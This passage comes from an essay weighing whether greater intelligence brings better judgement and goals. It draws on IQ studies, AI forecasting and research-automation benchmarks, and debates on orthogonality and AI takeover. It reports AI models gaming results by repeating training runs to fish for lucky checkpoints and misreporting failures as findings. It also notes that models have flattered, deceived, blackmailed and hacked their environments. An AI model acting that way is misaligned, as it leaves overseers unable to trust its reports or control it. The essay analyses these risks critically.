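| No relationship | 0 | 50% |

These are averages. Sackett and colleagues explain their revision in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, where they urge employers to consider how much the correlation varies around them. The 2022 analysis also suggested that structured interviews may predict job performance better than intelligence tests do, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance?*, an article from SIOP, a professional society of work psychologists. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers by the same rules.

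Income and health show a similar pattern. In a 2007 review of studies that followed people from youth into adulthood, Tarmo Strenze found a correlation of 0.23 between test scores and later income, only a little higher than the 0.18 between parents' social and economic status and later income. In 2011 Catherine Calvin and colleagues pooled 16 studies of more than a million people and found that those who scored 15 IQ points higher in youth had a 24% lower risk of death during the follow-up. The link weakened considerably when they adjusted for education and adult circumstances, so intelligent people may live longer partly because they get safer and better-paid jobs, not just because they make better decisions about their health.

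Andreessen is therefore right about the direction of these effects, but they are much smaller than his wording suggests. An optimist could still expect a very large increase in ability to improve performance greatly, but this assumes that the relationship stays linear far beyond anyone the researchers tested. On that assumption, if each step up in ability raises performance by 0.3 of a step, ten steps up would raise it by three, which would put an average worker ahead of more than 99% of people.

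### Individual gains and shared gains

Even a strong correlation between intelligence and success wouldn't show that everyone would gain if everyone became more intelligent. Suppose ten people apply for one job and the most able gets it. If all ten became more able by the same amount, the same person would get the job and the other nine would still be turned down. Much of the benefit a person gets from intelligence is an advantage over someone else, as when the better lawyer wins in court.

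An inventor's income can also greatly understate what the inventor's intelligence is worth to everyone else. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. To find out whether this understatement is larger than the opposite error, researchers need to compare groups, not individuals.

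Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos did this in an experiment published in 2019. They gave participants an intelligence test and, without telling them, divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups. Within each group, pairs then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. In each round, both players chose whether to cooperate. If both did, each earned 48 units, and if neither did, each earned 25. If only one cooperated, that player earned 12 and the other 50. After every round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner.

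A player who betrays a cooperative partner gains 2 units at once. But if the partner then stops cooperating for good, the player loses 23 units in every later round, or about 69 over the three more rounds that players can expect on average. The more and less intelligent groups cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then became almost universal in the more intelligent groups, but not in the others. Intelligence had a larger and more lasting effect than agreeableness or conscientiousness, two personality traits that one might expect to matter more.

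This is good evidence for the optimist, because the more intelligent groups became better off as a whole without anyone losing. But when the game was likely to end sooner, the two kinds of group cooperated equally often, so the more intelligent players were apparently working out what would earn them more, not just being kinder. Cooperation can also hurt outsiders. Two companies that agree to keep their prices high are playing much the same game, and their customers pay more as a result.

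### Biases that intelligence does not reduce

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players knew the payoffs and could learn from their mistakes. Keith Stanovich and Richard West have studied judgement in situations where nothing warns people that they are making a mistake. In one experiment, they told American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the people in another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same facts about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with high SAT scores favoured their own country as much as students with low scores did.

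Stanovich and West found that several other well-known biases also had little or no relation to intelligence when each person saw only one version of a question. When the same person saw both versions, more intelligent students were more likely to answer consistently. They explain this by saying that intelligence mainly helps people override a first impression, and does less to help them notice that it needs overriding. In a 2012 study with Russell Meserve, they found that people with higher scores were no less biased than people with lower scores but were, if anything, more inclined to think others were more biased than themselves.

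A simple procedure can sometimes improve a decision without making anyone more intelligent. Someone deciding whether to ban a foreign car, for example, can ask what they would think if the two countries were swapped, and a government could require its officials to ask this.

Dan Kahan and colleagues reached a more alarming conclusion about politics. They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

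| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

The cream appears to work if you look only at the largest number in the table. But the rash got better in 75% of the patients who used it and 84% of those who didn't, so the cream seems to do harm. People who were good with numbers were more likely to get this right. Other participants saw the same figures labelled as data on how banning concealed handguns affects crime, and their politics made a large difference to whether they got the answer right. People who were good with numbers were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favoured their side than when it contradicted it. Among people who were bad with numbers, the gap was 25 points.

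Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their mathematical ability selectively, checking a first impression only when they dislike it. Later studies have not supported their most striking finding, that political bias grows with numerical ability. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues in 2021 did not find this pattern, and neither did a 2023 study by Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand, which used a large sample chosen to represent the American public. It is safer to conclude only that being good with numbers does not reliably protect people from political bias.

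### Wise reasoning and well-being

Igor Grossmann and colleagues tested something closer to wisdom in a study published in 2013. They had 241 adults in Michigan, aged 25 to 93, read about conflicts between groups and between individuals and discuss aloud how each might develop. Raters who didn't know the study's purpose scored the answers for signs of wise reasoning, such as recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, considering other people's perspectives and looking for a compromise. The participants also took tests of reasoning speed, memory and vocabulary.

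People who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships, brooded less and were less likely to die in the following five years. Intelligence test scores were not reliably linked to well-being, even though life satisfaction is on Andreessen's list. But this was one sample from one American state, and people may find it easier to be fair-minded when their lives are going well. Ali and colleagues, also writing in 2013, did find that among nearly 7,000 English adults, those with the lowest IQs were the least happy. Much of the difference was associated with lower incomes, worse health and more difficulty with everyday tasks.

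The human studies suggest that intelligence improves judgement most when people have a clear goal and can find out when they are wrong. The studies can't show whether this is also true of AI, because abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in a machine. Researchers therefore have to measure AI's judgement directly.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is the easiest kind of judgement to score, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Barbara Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 volunteers and found that people with higher cognitive ability tended to be more accurate, but so did those who were more open-minded, knew more about politics, deliberated longer or revised their forecasts more often.

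The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems, or bots, and professional human forecasters answer the same questions without seeing each other's answers. One question in early 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. For a question with a fixed set of answers, the score that compares the two teams is

100 × ln(*b*/*p*),

where *b* is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and *p* is the probability that the professionals gave it. A negative average means that the professionals did better. The third column of the table turns each score into an example in which the professionals gave 80% to the right answer.

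| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Equivalent forecast by the bots | Professionals clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 71% | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 73% | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 67% | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 65% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% | No |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculated that if the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the last one about 94% of the time. That is a statistical tie, but it doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. The spring result, for instance, was compatible with a true average score anywhere from −4.87 to 2.37, which in the example would put the bots' forecast anywhere from 76% to 82%.

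Individually, the best people still forecast better than the best bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots helps only if someone can tell which ones to trust. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best.

Other comparisons are less certain. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable over time.

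Many of the benchmark's questions also came with a current price from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price reflects how likely they think each event is. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. An AI system could do well on these questions by copying the market, which would show good sense about whom to trust but no independent judgement.

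Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a related objection. It describes a case in which there was prominent news but the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had given no actual signal. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right, whereas an AI system that follows market prices will move when the market moves. The warning is fair, but it applies to systems that depend on markets, not to AI forecasters in general. Good Judgment also sells human forecasts, and the large lead it cites for professionals on Metaculus had almost disappeared by 2026.

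In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reported that bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest's rankings don't depend on his opinion. AFP later reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems had finished first and second.

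Ordinary models given simple instructions have improved less steadily. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that such bots came 37th in the cup in summer 2025, 23rd that autumn and 33rd in spring 2026, although the number of human entrants had roughly doubled by then. The winning systems are more elaborate. For instance, the best bot in Metaculus's spring tournament ran several news searches, consulted more than one model and combined the results of repeated attempts. Some of the improvement in AI forecasting therefore comes from people designing better procedures for using the models.

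These contests test judgement about probabilities over a few months. Someone else has picked the questions and specified exactly what counts as a yes. A forecaster this good could give a council considering a dam a better estimate of the building cost or the chance of a flood next winter, but the council would first have to know to ask those questions.

### Knowing when not to answer

Good judgement includes recognising when one doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. It reports how often a model that can't give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as 59%. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* put it at 50% for Anthropic's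 Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions. The first gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 40, or about 24 questions, and declines to answer the rest, so about 72% of the answers it gives are right. The second gives wrong answers to only 4% of the 40, or one or two questions, so about 97% of its answers are right. Although both can correctly answer the same number of questions, a doctor could rely on the second while checking far fewer of its answers.

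The rate of guessing doesn't follow general ability. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra above Gemini 4 Carbon on its overall intelligence index, but Gemini 4 Carbon guesses far less often. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 score 60 and 59 on the index, yet one guesses more than four times as often as the other. The firm ran some models at different levels of effort, which may explain part of the gap.

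For the optimist, the low rates matter as much as the high ones, because they show that a very capable model can hold back when it lacks a fact, so frequent guessing is avoidable. Guessing less isn't always better, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. It is also easier to notice ignorance on a short factual question than to notice in the middle of a long project that the whole approach is wrong.

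### Choosing and managing research

Three projects in 2026 tested whether AI could run research, and all three found a large gap between technical skill and judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. Each agent had six days, internet access, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

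The agents did all the engineering without help, and their proposed directions closely resembled those of the original researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented negative results as findings when the data were too weak to support them. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They consulted AI reviewers over dozens of rounds of revision. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that human experts later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. The experts rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

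The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer. Still, the agents did not run out of time, and someone with good judgement who had read those reviews would have started again. Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 and repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways. Both models are older than the best ones of late 2026, and two projects are a very small sample.

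The second test, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), asked models to invent an AI training method as good as one people had recently discovered. The task had a clear numerical score, so the models did not have to decide what counted as success. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. After an adjustment for speed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older methods, while Claude Fable 5 found nothing that worked.

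Both models also reported inflated results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If chance alone makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value, so a method that doesn't help can look like an improvement. The models' records show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that scored well by chance. A researcher who relies on such a system has to check all its results, which takes up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

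Newer models, which had probably seen the human discovery during training, did better but still didn't match it. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out a good idea remains difficult even for a system that already knows it. They add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

The third test used ordinary office work at Epoch AI, the research group that Owen and Bye also write for. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) graded models on tasks such as planning a research project and designing a graphic, by the standards they apply to their colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models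 it was testing. This was a failure of judgement more than of skill, since even a beginner might have wondered why so many answers were blank.

Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that involved judgement or learning a style from examples. They also warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job, because they would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had handed it in. But they had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt.

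In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that by November none of six models reached the standard for an employee on any task. But their results had diverged, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's general index of ability. Hong also found that models tended to prefer their own work to better work by people. This could slow any attempt to improve AI judgement by having models grade one another.

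### Paid freelance work

Freelance projects test a different mixture of skill and judgement, because a client's instructions leave many choices open. An architect's client may specify the rooms but not what would look awkward. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work, and the index measures how often the AI's work is at least as good.

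| Date | Best AI system | Projects done at least as well as by the professional |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at the index's launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The middle figure comes from Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last from Anthropic's own announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The rise is equivalent to going from 6 of the 240 projects to about 99 in 13 months. Some of the rise is due to better software around the models, since the centre's July results also used improved tools.

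When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index, they found that many of the early failures were incomplete work or unusable files, which have little to do with judgement. But almost half of the failures involved work that was below a professional standard. To get from 2.5% to 41.3%, systems had to produce much more work that evaluators find acceptable, so their sense of what a client would want has probably improved too. However, the clients had already decided that the projects were worth doing, and a freelancer with very good judgement might have told some of them that they needed something else.

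### How fast judgement is catching up

Judgement has improved along with problem-solving ability in forecasting and freelance work, but it has lagged in research and, for some models, in recognising what they don't know. One possible explanation is feedback. Developers can score a forecast within months and a factual answer immediately, so they can reward a model for being right. A research plan may take a year to test, and few people are qualified to grade it. Similarly, in the human studies, intelligence helped most where mistakes were easy to see. But feedback can't be the whole explanation. Developers could easily penalise wrong guesses, yet some evidently haven't done so enough, and freelance work improved quickly even though people have to grade it by hand.

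What developers choose to reward also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly and surprisingly bad at working out what the user wants. This is one commentator's opinion, based partly on early user reactions, but it fits the measurements. GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points over its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index but scored the same 65% on Epoch AI's office tasks.

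Claude Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1's 65% on the same tasks, so it would be rash to treat any of these gaps as permanent. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, an Epoch AI researcher describes trying to hand over some of his own work in February 2026. AI failed every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade. In forecasting, a gap that had been growing until mid-2025 almost closed within a year. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that models were getting better even at research tasks that are hard to score, while the length of the mostly software tasks they could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

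These trends are a reason to expect better judgement in work where experts broadly agree on what is good. Experienced researchers can usually recognise a badly designed experiment, so their verdicts could be used to train AI systems as well as to test them. The hardest part of the town's decision about its dam offers no agreed verdicts to train on, because a panel of townspeople and valley families would grade an AI system's recommendation differently, for the same reasons that their votes would differ.

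## Whether more intelligence leads to better goals and uses

An AI system that helped the town build its dam and one that helped the valley families stop it could be equally intelligent. An optimist might hope that a far more intelligent system would see which side ought to win and want that side to win. Aristotle thought cleverness could serve any goal, good or bad. If he was right, step 5 of the optimistic argument depends on what goals people give AI and how they use it.

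### Reason and desire

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the philosopher David Hume argued that reasoning can show people how to get what they want but can't by itself make them want anything. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts. If he didn't care about paying them, knowing the total wouldn't move him to do anything. Hume concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions", using "passions" to mean all desires and emotions, including mild ones.

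Hume argued that desires, unlike beliefs, don't describe the world and so can't be false. In his view, a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or if the person chooses means that won't work. Someone who wants a fruit because it looks delicious will stop wanting it when they learn that it tastes awful. If there is no such mistake, reason can't correct the desire, so Hume accepted that it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger.

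Intelligence can still do a lot to improve how people act. If parents refuse a vaccine because they wrongly believe it is dangerous, correcting the belief may be enough, since they already want their child to be well. Hume's view can also explain why kindness looks like a product of intelligence. He counted benevolence and kindness to children among the calm desires, which disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reasoning.

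Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) applies a similar idea to machines. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, one an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might want only to count grains of sand or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. For example, an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

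The thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Even if believing that something is good always gives an agent some desire to do it, another desire could be stronger, as when a smoker lights another cigarette while sincerely thinking they ought to quit.

But the thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers on AI risk for moving from the claim that hostile AI is possible to the claim that it is likely. The criticism is fair, and Bostrom himself notes that the thesis doesn't establish how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal. The thesis does refute the view that superintelligence guarantees good goals. Optimists who think good goals are only likely can accept it, but they need evidence about the systems that developers actually build.

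### Whether a superintelligence would discover moral truths

The case against Bostrom begins by comparing morality to mathematics, where a theorem is equally true whether a human or an AI proves it. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), if moral truths are objective in the same way, an AI that is a genuine moral agent would adopt them whether or not its designers wanted it to. People took thousands of years to recognise that slavery was wrong, and a more intelligent mind might have seen it at once.

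The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that this hope requires three claims to be true together:

1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (a strong form of moral cognitivism).
3. Any such agent that learns them will act on them (a strong form of moral internalism).

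All three are controversial. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality. About 65% accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, often in a weaker form than the hope requires. At most 41%, then, accepted or leaned towards both. The survey can't settle whether these views are true, but it does show that the optimist is relying on a minority position.

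Internalism is the hardest of the three to defend for a machine. Häggström considers an AI that wants only to win games of Go. It could easily work out that killing everyone would increase the world's suffering, but would probably react with "Yes, but so what". Dung compares such a machine to an amoralist, a person who can write excellent papers on ethics but feels no inclination to behave well. Strict internalists reply that an amoralist doesn't sincerely judge anything to be wrong, and only uses the word as other people do. This doesn't reassure Dung, because a machine could still say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and philosophers would disagree only about whether it had been sincere.

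Reflection wouldn't necessarily change the machine's goal either. Häggström imagines a superintelligence that wants only paperclips and considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer, so it doesn't switch. Similarly, a loving parent would refuse a drug that made them happily indifferent to their children. Häggström admits that his argument assumes a machine can have a fixed goal of this kind, an assumption that would be false if all three claims about morality were true.

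In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) gives a reason to expect less rigid goals. Even "make paperclips" is too vague for a programmer to spell out completely, since it leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. A superintelligence would have to learn the details of its final goal, and Petersen thinks this involves reasoning about the goal and making it fit with everything else the system believes and wants. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, most people think his new goal is better, not just different.

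Petersen is right that the line between means and ends is often blurred. But he also mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who wanted to maximise suffering could be perfectly consistent. Petersen replies that consistency leads to ethical behaviour when an agent also has certain beliefs, and he starts from what people owe their future selves. He describes a woman who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. To save money, she books a Tuesday operation with too little anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she might have to hire people to force her to go. Anyone with plans needs to cooperate with their future self, but it is much harder to show that a machine must also cooperate with people who don't share its goals.

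Even a moral superintelligence might not be good for people. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) treats benefit to people as a separate requirement and calls it folly to bet humanity's future on all the necessary premises being true. An AI that followed Kant's ethics, for instance, might refuse to lie or kill but not care whether people flourished. Häggström recalls a more extreme case from Bostrom. If pleasure were all that mattered, a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace human beings with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way.

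People might not agree on the best goals even if they all had superintelligent advisers. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles. Almost everyone now values health and wealth, because these help with nearly any goal. Once AI had supplied plenty of both, people would have to choose between more specific ideals, such as living in constant bliss and getting what they wanted. Some would also ignore the advice, because a person can want to help a friend or fight racism without wanting to do whatever turns out to be best.

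### Whether peace is the intelligent choice

Mo Gawdat, a former executive at Google X, told Info-Tech that abundant intelligence could "literally solve every problem". His argument that intelligence leads to good behaviour doesn't depend on moral truths. According to *Why Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton Is Wrong About A.I*, he argues that intelligence brings order to chaos, and that the most intelligent way of doing so uses the least energy and does the least harm. He concludes that the most intelligent beings will also be the most peaceful, because war is wasteful.

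More intelligence can help people avoid harmful conflicts. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 20. War would leave each country with 50 − 20 = 30 on average, while splitting the land equally without fighting would give each 50. Countries sometimes fight anyway because one of them overestimates its chances, and better forecasting would make that mistake rarer. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, the more intelligent players learned to cooperate when they expected to keep meeting the same partner.

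Now suppose one country is certain to win and would lose only 1 by fighting. It can get 99 by going to war, so it won't accept less than 99 in a peace deal, and the weaker country does best to hand over nearly everything. That deal avoids fighting and wastes no energy. But if AI became far more powerful than people, peace on those terms would be no reason for hope, because people could lose nearly everything without a war, as the ants do to Harris's builder.

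Gawdat also treats waste as if it were the same for everyone. A farm is a good use of land to someone who wants food, but a waste to someone who wants a data centre there. An efficient agent avoids destroying what it values, so Gawdat needs a further reason to think AI will value people.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the standard argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. According to that argument, superintelligent AI could destroy humanity because it would be beyond human control and because any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the claim about control requires general intelligence, which includes the human ability to reconsider one's goals. They think the claim about goals is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

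They illustrate the charge with an imaginary Go program that realises it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or by killing everyone. They ask why a program that can think so far beyond the board couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. This is a real difference in ability, and it supports their view that "problem solving" is too crude a description of what both do. But the general never questions the goal of winning the war. She revises her intermediate goals to serve a final one, as Bostrom expects a superintelligence to do. To support their argument, Müller and Cannon need a general who asks whether the war is just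 and stops fighting if it isn't.

Häggström replies that the Go program could consider and reject the thought that some things matter more than winning. Greater intelligence makes people less likely to believe the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "matters" means "helps win games of Go" to the program, then the thought that something matters more than winning is also false. This reply works only if there is no objective standard of what matters, so the dispute again depends on the three claims about morality. The argument for AI risk holds as long as any of them might be false, since a risk is only a possibility.

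Optimists can make the same switch in what they mean by "intelligence". Step 1 defines it in the instrumental sense, as the ability to solve problems, and the evidence for step 4, such as proofs and working programs, is evidence of that ability. Anyone who then expects AI to choose good goals because it is so intelligent is also using the word to mean wisdom or moral insight. Gawdat does this when he moves from efficiency to harmlessness. Ng's definition of intelligence as the ability to make good decisions makes the switch easy to miss.

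An optimist can avoid it by using the instrumental sense throughout and adding a separate premise, that people will choose good goals for AI and succeed in making it pursue them. Amodei doesn't take this premise for granted in *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, suddenly appearing somewhere in the world. He notes that they might be obedient or have very strange motives, and that obedient ones could work for terrorists or a dictator. Müller and Cannon also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly.

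### How training shapes an AI system's goals

Present AI systems give some evidence about how goals and abilities are related. Dung observes that developers can train a system to become excellent at earning almost any reward they specify. The reward comes from outside the system, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. Some video game programs learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned more points than playing the game properly. They were very good at a pointless activity, which fits the orthogonality thesis. Dung leaves open whether such arbitrary rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

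Language models are a less clear case, because they learn from human writing before developers reward them for anything. Amodei thinks they pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from this writing and that later training mostly selects among these. This makes single-minded paperclip production less likely, but good behaviour still isn't certain, since the writing includes stories of machines that rebel. A model might also take a moral idea to an extreme, for example by deciding that humans deserve extinction for how they treat animals.

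Amodei describes training as more like growing something than building it. Developers want models to follow instructions, but models have flattered and deceived people, resorted to blackmail, and cheated by hacking their software environments. Some of these faults, such as blackmail, take considerable intelligence, so more intelligence would not by itself remove them.

Some pessimists argue that training will inevitably make powerful AI dangerous. They say a system that practises many kinds of task may learn that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and then seek power over people too. Amodei replies that this argument assumes a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, which is not what his company's researchers have found. He adds that how training generalises has repeatedly been mysterious and hard to predict from first principles.

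Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, because Lindsey was describing what often happens, and they found some methods that carried over to new situations and one that didn't. Developers can apparently influence a model's values, but they can't yet rely on that influence to hold in situations unlike those used in training.

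### Whose problems get solved

If developers did make AI reliably do what its users wanted, it would solve its users' problems, and the users with the most money could use the most AI. Suppose 1,000 rich people would each pay $2,000 for a cure for baldness, and 10,000 poor people could each pay $50 for a cure for a fatal parasite. The baldness cure would earn $2 million and the parasite cure $500,000. If each cure costs $1 million to develop, a company seeking a profit will develop only the one for baldness.

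More intelligence could help the poorer patients without changing anyone's values. If AI cut the cost of developing a cure to $400,000, both cures would be profitable. This is the best case for Ng's kind of optimism, in which cheap intelligence reaches people who could never afford an expert. But patients who can pay nothing would still depend on a government or charity choosing to work on their disease.

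Making problems easier to solve doesn't help when people's goals conflict. A government that wants to identify everyone at a protest and a protester who wants to stay anonymous can't both succeed. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) argues that a deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain weapons that could kill nearly everyone. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would have let it succeed. Nielsen therefore thinks how much power AI confers matters more than whether a human or the AI is in charge.

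### Attack and defence

An AI that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers break in or help defenders fix the flaws first.

Defenders can also try to prove that a program is secure. Experts spent about 20 person-years doing this for seL4, the core of one operating system. AI could greatly reduce the work such proofs require, since models can already write very long proofs for Lean to check.

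A proof can help a defender more than an ordinary search for bugs can, because a defender has to close every way in and an attacker needs only one. If a program has 100 independent parts and each has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Searching can reduce that chance, but a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, however clever the attacker is.

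However, a proof covers only the stated property. A proof that a program never crashes with a memory error does not protect against an employee who gives a password to a stranger.

How quickly people install repairs also affects which side gains more. Suppose both sides learn of a flaw on the same day. The software company needs five days to write a repair and its customers take another 25 to install it, while attackers need 20 days to write an attack. The table shows what happens if AI makes both sides' programmers ten times as fast.

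| | Repair written | Customers protected | Attack ready | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Day 5 | Day 30 | Day 20 | 10 days |
| Programmers ten times as fast | Day 0.5 | Day 25.5 | Day 2 | 23.5 days |
| Customers also install the repair in one day | Day 0.5 | Day 1.5 | Day 2 | None |

The same AI more than doubles the danger when installation is the bottleneck and eliminates it when installation is quick.

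Defence may be much harder in biology. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine takes time to test and manufacture. Nielsen describes how researchers accidentally made mousepox far more lethal, and later work made it deadly even to vaccinated mice. He worries that a similar change to smallpox could do the same in humans. He also thinks the order of discoveries matters, because a missile shield is much more useful if it arrives before the missiles. So optimists have good reason to want AI to work on defences first, but somebody has to decide that it should.

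### Using AI to solve the problems AI creates

Many optimists also expect AI to solve the problems that AI creates, including alignment. Andreessen says much the same about technology in general. AI could, for example, write proofs that software is secure, which would protect people from attacks that AI makes easier. If AI can do a growing share of research, it could also work on alignment by testing training methods, looking for signs of deception and examining far more of a model's behaviour than people have time to read.

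An obvious objection to using AI to solve alignment is that the plan is circular. To rely on an AI system's solution, people must either already trust the system or be able to check its work. If they knew how to build a system they could trust, they would already have solved much of the problem.

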